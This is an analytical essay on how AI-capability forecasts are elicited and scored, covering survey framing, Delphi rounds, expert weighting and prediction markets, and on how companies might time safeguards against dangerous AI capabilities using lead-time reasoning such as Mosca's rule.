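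AI Impacts says that people "consistently" give later forecasts when they answer with probabilities rather than years. Levermore checked ten of the 2016 tasks and disagreed. He found that answering with probabilities gave later forecasts for five tasks, earlier forecasts for two and no difference for three. He seems to have misclassified one of the five, transcribing speech. The published median was ten years when people were asked when the chance would reach 50%, but 65% when they were asked for the chance within ten years, so answering with probabilities gave the earlier forecast.

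A larger check is possible with 24 of the 32 tasks. For each of these, the respondents who gave dates said the chance would reach 10%, 50% or 90% in ten years, so their answers can be compared directly with the other group's ten-year probabilities.

| Chance within ten years, according to those who gave dates | Tasks | Average chance, according to those who gave probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 9% |
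| 50% | 15 | 42% |
| 90% | 6 | 51% |

Asking for probabilities instead of dates gave a later forecast for 15 tasks, the same forecast for five and an earlier one for four. The shift to later forecasts was largest for tasks that one group thought almost certain. People who name three dates may put them too close together, which would make them look surer than they are.

None of this shows which form of the question produces more accurate forecasts, because a later forecast is more accurate only if the event comes late. Grace and colleagues found "no clear guidance" on this and averaged the answers to the two forms. The ten-year forecasts came due in mid-2026, so both groups can now be scored on the same 24 tasks. As of December 2026, ten of these have a clear outcome and the other 14 are in doubt.

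| Treatment of the 14 doubtful tasks | Brier score, dates | Brier score, probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Count them all as feasible | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Count none as feasible | 0.33 | 0.21 |

The two forms of question did about equally well on the clear cases, and either could be more accurate overall, depending on how the disputed cases are graded. Averaging the two forecasts is a sensible hedge because the squared error of the average is never larger than the average of the two squared errors, though the better form alone might have a smaller error.

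### What counts as the event

A task can be feasible without anyone having done it, so a consistent forecaster should give "feasible" at least as high a probability as "has happened". Levermore notes that questions about what has happened would be easier to score. But they require a guess about what companies will choose to build, so a wrong answer may be weak evidence of how well a forecaster understands the technology.

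Asking about jobs instead of tasks can change the answer even more. The 2016 survey asked some researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every job. Jobs consist of tasks, so the date for jobs should not be later. Yet Grace and colleagues found that the forecasts reached a 50% chance after 45 years for all tasks and after 122 years for all jobs. The median probability of reaching the milestone within 20 years was 10% for tasks and 0.01% for jobs. Among those who gave dates, the median was 40 years for machines that could do every task, but 50 years for machines that could do the single job of AI researcher.

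The gap between the forecasts for tasks and for jobs was more than sixty years in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and Grace and colleagues say they don't know why. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about all jobs came after questions about four particular jobs, including surgeon, and a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. (In 2023, 91 people named a computing or mathematical job, more than any other kind.) Some respondents may also have been thinking about when employers would replace people, despite instructions to consider only feasibility.

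Thinking about particular jobs may also remind people that all jobs are automatable only when the last one is. If ten jobs each have an independent 90% chance of being automatable by some date, the chance that all ten are is 0.9^10, or about 35%. But the same reasoning applies to tasks, so it can't justify forecasting an earlier date for tasks than for jobs, and at least one of the two forecasts must be badly wrong.

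Forecasters may misunderstand a question even when it is carefully defined. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to define a threefold acceleration of AI progress in terms of "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms. Some participants' written explanations still suggested they had understood the event differently.

A precise test can also be easier than the event it stands for. In early 2026 the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on the institute's forecasting benchmark by 2028, while the median expert said 2030. The superforecasters' early date may partly reflect an easy test rather than great confidence in AI. Good Judgment reports that many of them thought the benchmark favoured AI, and one pointed out that, with enough attempts, some system would pass by chance.

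### Forecasting what other people will say

Some questions have no outcome that everyone would accept. In 2025 the institute's monthly panel read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. To make the answers scorable, the organisers asked what share of the panel would choose each description as the best match at the end of 2030. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose rapid progress, but *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported this share of votes as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

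Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it comes, 90% of the panel will say so, and if it doesn't, 20% will say so anyway. The expected share is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

That is the expert's best answer because the organisers score by squared error. If they scored by absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely case, and 23% is not the best answer under either rule.

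The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, uses a similar example and credits a reader, Yarrow Bouchard, with first noticing the mistake. A footnote had added to the confusion by describing yet another question, the probability that the panel would choose each description. The institute corrected three passages to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose rapid progress.

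The correction can't show what the respondents meant. The question and its descriptions filled three and a half pages, and one superforecaster admitted misreading it. Ezra Karger of the institute replied that the error did not greatly affect the survey's results, which rested on several kinds of evidence. He also defended asking about the panel, because it gives even a stubborn expert a reason to report what others will conclude. titotal proposed asking for both the plain probability and a scorable forecast of the panel's vote. This would take longer but separate people's views of AI from their views of the panel.

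In spring 2026 the panel answered a simpler question of this kind by estimating the probability that more than half of its members would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The question defined AGI as affordable AI that outperforms 90% of professionals at almost all non-physical work. The median expert said 80% and, assuming it happened, gave 2050 as the middle date. The Forecasting Research Institute explains this in the text of its summary, but writes in a heading only that experts expect AGI by 2050.

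If an event has an 80% chance of happening, and a 50% chance of happening by 2050 if it happens at all, its overall chance by 2050 is only 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8). The experts put the conditional chance at 75% by 2065, so a straight line between the two dates gives an even overall chance by about 2057. This is approximate because it combines medians that may come from different people.

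### Percentages, odds and words

The form of the answer matters most for unlikely events. The institute asked members of the public how likely humans were to go extinct by 2100. The median answer was 5% when they gave a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when they gave odds after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. The first figure is 750,000 times the second.

An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute wrote, in a comment below the announcement of its 2022 tournament, that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee thought the effect was probably smaller in the tournament, because experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters were used to probabilities. Nobody can check whether the percentages or the odds were closer to the truth.

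Forecasts in words are even harder to judge. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed one hundred innovations that they called "very likely" by the end of the century. Richard Albright's review of the list, *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), reports that a panel judged fewer than half of them to be good and timely. If "very likely" meant 80% and 45 of the items succeeded, the list's Brier score would be 0.37, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. If it meant 60%, the score would be 0.27.

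### Delphi surveys

In a Delphi survey, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then answer again. This is meant to let them learn from each other without one senior person dominating the discussion.

Japan has run national surveys of this kind about every five years since 1971, according to NISTEP, the government institute responsible for them. Experts estimate when each item on a long list will be achieved, up to 30 years ahead. The surveys up to 1997 used two rounds of questionnaires, according to Japan SPOTLIGHT (2015). Japan is the only country with an uninterrupted series, according to Yokoo in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, so its surveys offer a rare chance to check old forecasts.

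The table uses data from the Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) to show what graders found about twenty years after each survey.

| Survey | Fully achieved | Partly achieved | Not achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth | 10% | 58% | 32% |

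The institute reports that about 70% of the items came true, but most of those were only partial successes. The figures also don't measure whether the dates were right. An item that arrived ten years late could still count as a success, and some items counted as unachieved were not yet due. The share of full successes fell with each survey, perhaps because later lists were harder or the graders became stricter.

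The Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) describes a newer, more careful check of the surveys from the 1990s. Graders make a first judgment, look for published evidence that an item has been achieved, and consult experts where the evidence is inconclusive.

Asking experts the same questions again changes their answers. Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, found that opinions converged in the later round, and that the expected date moved later by two or three years for about 20% of topics. But closer agreement doesn't necessarily make a forecast more accurate. If three experts say 2030, 2040 and 2050, and then move to 2035, 2040 and 2045, they look surer, but their median is still 2040, so the group forecast is exactly as good as before. Testing whether the extra round helped would require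 comparing the dates from both rounds with what happened, and the table doesn't include that comparison.

### Giving better experts more weight

An ordinary average counts every expert equally. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The organisers know the answers to these questions, but the experts don't.

For each unknown quantity, an expert gives three values that the true answer should fall below 5%, 50% and 95% of the time, respectively. These values form four ranges, and over 20 test questions the true answer should fall in them about 1, 9, 9 and 1 times if the expert is calibrated. The calibration score is roughly the chance that a calibrated expert would miss that pattern by at least as much as this one did. An information score rewards experts whose three values are close together. The expert's weight is the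 product of the two scores, and organisers can exclude anyone whose calibration is too poor.

Take two invented experts, Rosa and Tomas.

| | Rosa | Tomas |
|---|---|---|
| Times the truth fell in each range | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 4, 6, 6, 4 |
| Calibration score | 0.62 | 0.006 |
| Information score | 1 | 2 |
| Product | 0.62 | 0.012 |
| Share of the weight | 98% | 2% |

Suppose Rosa gives a milestone a 30% chance of being reached within ten years and Tomas gives it 80%. A simple average is 55%, but Cooke's method, which weights experts by how well they do on test questions with known answers, gives 31%. Tomas gave narrower ranges than Rosa on those questions, but he gets little weight because the truth fell outside his ranges eight times when he should have expected two.

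Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017). They took 33 professional studies, set the experts' weights using 80% of each study's test questions, and scored the combined forecasts on the other 20%, repeating this for every such split. Performance weighting had a better combined score than equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. It scored better because it gave narrower ranges, though its calibration on the held-out questions was somewhat worse.

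Those test questions were mostly about measurable quantities in fields such as health and natural hazards. A similar test for technology thresholds would be hard to write, because experts already know whether most past thresholds were crossed. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) review other ways to identify skilled forecasters when outcomes are years away, including "intersubjective" measures, which compare people's forecasts with each other. These measures can be used before the outcome is known, but they could reward people for making the same mistake.

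### Trends, opinions and distance

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues examined nine attributes of past forecasts in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013). Only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts made with quantitative methods were more accurate, as were those with shorter horizons, even though the scoring rule allowed larger errors for longer horizons.

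Carie Mullins, who co-wrote the study, had led a related analysis for the US Defense Department in 2012. It found that quantitative trends predicted timing better than opinion did, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

The comparison doesn't prove that an expert would do better by extrapolating a trend instead. Forecasters use trends where somebody has measured steady progress, and such technologies may be easier to predict by any method. Choosing the trend also takes judgment, as in Go, where one extrapolation missed by a year and another by 24 years.

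Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, so adding a few years to every date would not have reliably corrected them. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though the reason is not clear from the data. By contrast, AI researchers in the 2016 survey were much too optimistic about robots.

### Medians, debate, prizes and markets

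A group's median forecast is usually more accurate than its typical member's, as it was in the 2022 tournament, but it hides disagreement. Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the variation in their experts' forecasts to differences between people and the rest to each person's own uncertainty. When asked whether AI would help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, a quarter of the experts gave a probability above 81% and a quarter gave one below 30%. The choice between median and mean also matters, especially for rare events. If three experts say 1%, 1% and 40%, their median is 1% and their mean is 14%.

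Debate, as in the 2022 tournament, lets forecasters see each other's reasons as well as their numbers. The best evidence that working together improves accuracy comes from an earlier tournament on world politics, in which Barbara Mellers and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned forecasters to work in teams or alone. The teams were more accurate, though most of the questions resolved within months.

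Prizes can encourage forecasters to put in effort, but also to exaggerate. Suppose eleven people all believe an event has a 60% chance, and a single prize goes to the most accurate. If everyone reports 60%, each has a one-in-eleven chance of winning the tie-break. If one person reports 70%, they win outright if the event happens, so by their own estimate they have a 60% chance of winning. Yet their expected squared error is slightly worse, at 0.25 instead of 0.24. Paying each person according to their own squared error, known as the Brier score, removes the incentive to exaggerate.

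In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens, and the price serves as a rough probability. This works less well for distant events if the traders' money earns no interest while they wait. If they could earn 5% a year elsewhere, a ten-year bet would have to return $1.63 per dollar staked to match that. Two traders can both expect to do as well as they would elsewhere only if their probabilities differ by at least 63 percentage points, compared with five points for a one-year bet. Markets also need clear resolution criteria, and even professional platforms often have to cancel questions or settle disputes.

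Much of the evidence for these methods comes from questions unlike a technology threshold.

| Method | Evidence on accuracy | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| Dates or probabilities | Unclear in the 2016 AI survey | Threshold events |
| Delphi rounds | Later checks, but no test of the extra round | Mostly threshold events |
| Cooke's weights | Better than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies | Mostly measured quantities |
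| Trend extrapolation | Better than opinion on timing | Dated technology forecasts |
| Medians | Better than the typical participant in 2022 | A mixture, with many slow-changing quantities |
| Teams | Better than working alone | Short-term political events |
| Markets | About as good as the best combined forecasts | Mostly short-term political events |

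## Using such forecasts to prepare for dangerous AI capabilities

Safeguards against dangerous AI take time to build. A company has to design filters for dangerous requests, test them against people who try to get round them, and protect the model from theft. It may have to decide when to start without knowing when a capability will arrive. A forecast's median date isn't enough for that decision, because a company that plans to finish by then has about an even chance of being late.

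### Mosca's rule

Cryptographers have already faced this problem. Mosca argued in 2015 that organisations must replace their encryption before a code-breaking quantum computer exists, and even earlier if their data must stay secret for a long time. Under the rule now named after him, it is already too late to protect all the data if the number of years it must stay secret plus the number of years needed to change systems is greater than the number of years until the machine arrives.

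The sum includes x, the time data must stay secret, because an attacker can copy encrypted data today and read it once the machine exists. Suppose a hospital must keep each record secret for ten years and needs five years to replace its encryption. If it starts now, it will use the old system until the end of 2031, and the last records encrypted with that system must stay secret until the end of 2041. The quantum experts surveyed in 2025 gave a 51–70% chance of a machine that breaks RSA-2048 within 15 years, so some of the hospital's records will probably become vulnerable before their ten years are up.

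In the AI version, y is the time needed to build safeguards and z is the time until the dangerous capability. If a model runs only on its developer's own computers, x is close to zero, because the developer can withdraw the model or add a filter later. But nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded or stolen, and its users may find ways to make it more capable. Safeguards for a downloadable model therefore have to be ready before its release, and protection against theft has to be ready before the model exists.

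The analogy also fails because a hospital has no influence over when a quantum computer arrives, while an AI company can decide not to build or release a model and so partly controls z. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restated a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. A company that kept this promise would always have safeguards in place before training or deploying such a model, but a competitor's model might still cause the harm.

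Anthropic has since replaced that policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI policy research institute, judges that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. If competition makes it harder for a company to wait, its position is closer to the hospital's.

The hospital also knows what to install, since standards for quantum-resistant encryption already exist. For some AI dangers, nobody yet knows how to build an adequate safeguard, so y is uncertain as well as z.

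### The chance of being late

In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's spring 2026 forecast, for example, the median expert gave artificial general intelligence (AGI) an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. If it does, the chance that it arrives by 2039 is 25%, and by 2050 it is 50%, the Forecasting Research Institute reports.

Suppose that AGI is the dangerous capability and that safeguards take exactly two years. The panel gave no figures for the years before 2039, so they are estimated here by assuming that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve that matches the panel's 2039 and 2050 dates. A wider version has the same median but twice the spread on the logarithmic scale, which moves the 25% date from 2039 to 2033. Both versions allow for the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century.

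| Work begins at the end of | Safeguards ready at the end of | Chance of being late, panel's spread | Chance of being late, wider spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2028 | 0.3% | 7% |
| 2030 | 2032 | 5% | 18% |
| 2036 | 2038 | 18% | 28% |
| 2048 | 2050 | 40% | 40% |

The spread doesn't matter to a company that aims for the median date, but it matters a great deal to one that wants to be safe. A company that accepts a 5% chance of being late can wait until the end of 2030 if it uses the panel's spread, but should have started in the middle of 2026 if it uses the wider one.

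There are good reasons to use a wider spread. The 25% date is the panel's median answer, so it reflects a typical expert's uncertainty but not the disagreement among experts. Across the panel's forecasts generally, disagreement accounts for about half of the variation, and including it would make the spread about 1.4 times as wide. Doubling the spread also leaves some room for overconfidence. The lead time is also a guess. If safeguards take five years instead of two, a company that starts now has a 3% chance of being late under the panel's spread and a 16% chance under the wider one.

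How much risk the company should accept depends on how much it saves by waiting. If the loss from being late would be 100 times what the company saves by waiting a year, waiting makes sense only while each year adds less than one percentage point to the chance of being late. With the panel's spread, the first year of waiting adds 0.6 points and the second adds 1.1, so the company should wait one year and start at the end of 2027. With the wider spread, the first year adds 3 points, so it should start now.

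### Forecasts for 2027 and forecasts for 2050

Other forecasters expect very capable AI much sooner than the panel does. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel has moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the detailed scenario *AI 2027*, also shortened its forecasts sharply in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. Three months earlier, even the forecaster among them who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

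The most important evidence for Lifland and colleagues was a study of Anthropic by METR. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their model had given less than a 4% chance of that happening by November.

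The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the test scores, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the estimate.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods, which put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. One extrapolates the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to investigate, and another extrapolates Anthropic's figures for the share of research tasks that AI has automated. But much of the data comes from Anthropic, so the agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it appears.

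The forecasts also concern different events.

| Event | What it requires | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI Researcher (AI Futures Project) | A leading company would rather have only AI researchers than only the world's best human ones | Likely in 2027 |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (AI Futures Project) | AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| AGI (expert panel) | AI on sale beats 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, for at most five times the cost of human labour, and most of the panel agrees that it exists | 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050 |

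Differing definitions could explain much of the gap between the first and last rows. AI could take over research inside one company years before anyone sells a system that does every office job well.

Most of the gap between the last two rows reflects a real disagreement about how AI will progress, not a difference in definitions. Beating top experts is harder than beating 90% of professionals, so Top-Expert-Dominating AI should come later than the panel's AGI, if anything. The panel's conditions on price, sale and agreement might delay its AGI by a few years. Yet the AI Futures Project gives the harder standard at least a 35% chance of being met before 2028, while the panel's AGI has about a 3% chance by then, even with the wider spread in the example.

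Timing may explain some of it, since the panel answered in April and May, before METR's study and the autumn's mathematical proofs. People can also agree about test scores but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* contrasts Eli Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. Their views differ partly because they disagree about how well benchmarks measure progress towards AGI.

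If a company needs two years to prepare, which of these forecasters it relies on matters more than which spread it uses. The AI Futures Project's forecast implies at least a 35% chance that work begun now will be late.

### Correcting forecasts for past errors

If forecasters have usually expected AI to progress too slowly, one could compensate by moving their current dates earlier. Much of the evidence for doing so comes from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. It found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, while AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

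Todd's own forecasts were also too slow. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it had already reached 94% by September 2026. He also reports a December 2024 survey in which AI researchers expected AI to solve a major open mathematics problem in about 2054. The estimate in the 2023 survey was about 2050, so researchers as a group did not expect this any sooner after a year of rapid progress.

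It is hard to know how large a correction to make. The forecasters of 2021 predicted only an eighth of the next year's improvement on the MATH test. The AI Digest respondents' forecast for 2025, a rise of 16 percentage points on FrontierMath, was almost exactly right. Multiplying it by eight to correct for the earlier error would have given a rise of 128 points, which is impossible on a test with a maximum of 100%.

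The many recent misses may also come largely from one mistake. Todd says his forecasts were often halfway between the faster trend that began in 2024 and the slower one before it, and the faster trend continued. A forecaster who now uses the faster trend has already fixed that mistake, and adjusting the forecast further would correct for it twice. Todd thinks he had fixed it by the end of 2025.

Some forecasters instead expected faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Moving the scenario's dates earlier would have made it less accurate. Forecasters also overestimated novices' success in the laboratory. A forecaster who scores well on a list of AI successes may only have a tendency to predict fast progress.

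The AI Futures Project's revisions show how hard it is to learn from recent errors. FutureSearch, which contributed to the original forecasts, recounts that during 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo postponed his median date for AI that outperforms the best engineers at AI companies to 2029, and Lifland postponed his to about 2032. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's date for a similar milestone, AI that a company would keep even if it meant losing its human programmers, from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that their forecasts "haven't changed much". The sharp revision came less than three months later. Anyone who had responded to the 2025 revisions by adding a year or two to the group's dates would, by the group's own later judgment, have moved them the wrong way.

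The argument for a correction is stronger for the expert panel. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, its experts raised their average forecast of AI's importance in 2040 only slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale. Their spring 2026 forecast for METR's task-length measure already looks too low, so they don't seem to have fully corrected for their earlier errors.

Forecasters made most of those errors while people were doing nearly all AI research. If AI is now speeding up the research, the old errors are a poor guide to the size of the new ones. Suppose the panel's 2050 date assumed the old pace. If the whole field now moved at twice that pace and stayed there, the remaining 24 years would shrink to 12, moving the date to 2038. METR's full range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace gives dates from about 2048 to 2034. Further acceleration would bring these dates closer, but the change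 would be smaller if the experts had already allowed for some acceleration.

### Waiting for a measured warning

A company could avoid arguments about dates by starting work on a safeguard when its models reach a set test score. This would have protected it from the worst errors in the 2023 mathematics forecasts, because rising scores showed rapid progress long before the dates researchers had given.

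But choosing the level still requires a forecast. Suppose a company decides that AI becomes dangerous when it can complete software tasks that take a skilled person a month, or about 160 hours, and that the safeguards will take two years to prepare. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, as it roughly has since 2024, it will double six times in those two years, so the company must start when AI can do 2.5-hour tasks. If the length doubles every seven months, the average pace since 2019, the company can wait until AI can do 15-hour tasks. METR measured 3.1 hours in May 2026, which means the company is already late if the faster pace continues but has plenty of time at the slower one.

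A test can also warn of a danger well before it is real. This may have happened when AI matched leading virologists on written tests but gave novices little measurable help in the laboratory. A company that acts on such a warning pays for safeguards before they are needed, which may be reasonable.

Late or ambiguous warnings are more dangerous. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic called a speed-up of more than 2 plausible in the private version of the same document, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of July 15 posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed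 Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review appeared on November 5, almost four months after July 15, and AI's task length doubles in about that time on the faster trend.

Anthropic's previous report relied partly on a survey of its own staff. In May, METR (2026) objected that the survey was small, that its questions were too coarse, and that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its finding of low risk.

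Sometimes a test neither confirms a danger nor rules it out. According to Bilge (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, a post for the campaign group ControlAI, OpenAI announced in August that it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking ability, its highest risk rating, in one of its models. A company in that position has to decide whether to act before it has a clear measurement, and it needs the safeguards immediately.

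### What company policies and laws require

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, contains the clearest request for dated forecasts. Companies that sign its safety chapter sort risks into tiers and estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier they have reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution and can draw on forecasts made with other companies, but they must explain their assumptions. The code is voluntary, though companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The estimate helps with planning, but the safeguards a company must apply depend on the tier its model has reached, not on the estimate.

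California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess whether a model has reached a dangerous threshold, but it doesn't require them to publish when they expect a model to reach one. GovAI traces this law, New York's RAISE Act and the AI Act partly to the safety frameworks that Anthropic and 11 other companies had adopted.

Those frameworks mostly link safeguards to what a model can do now, but Anthropic's 2025 policy also asked staff for informal forecasts of whether further training would raise a model's scores before the next round of tests. These forecasts covered only a period of months. They showed whether the company could safely wait until then to test again, but were little help with safeguards that take years to put in place.

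Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for safety work, and regular Risk Reports, some of which outside experts review. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met two of the roadmap's goals, which were to launch a set of ambitious research projects and to finish an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Even when Anthropic meets its goals on time, the schedule may be too slow, depending on when dangerous capabilities arrive.
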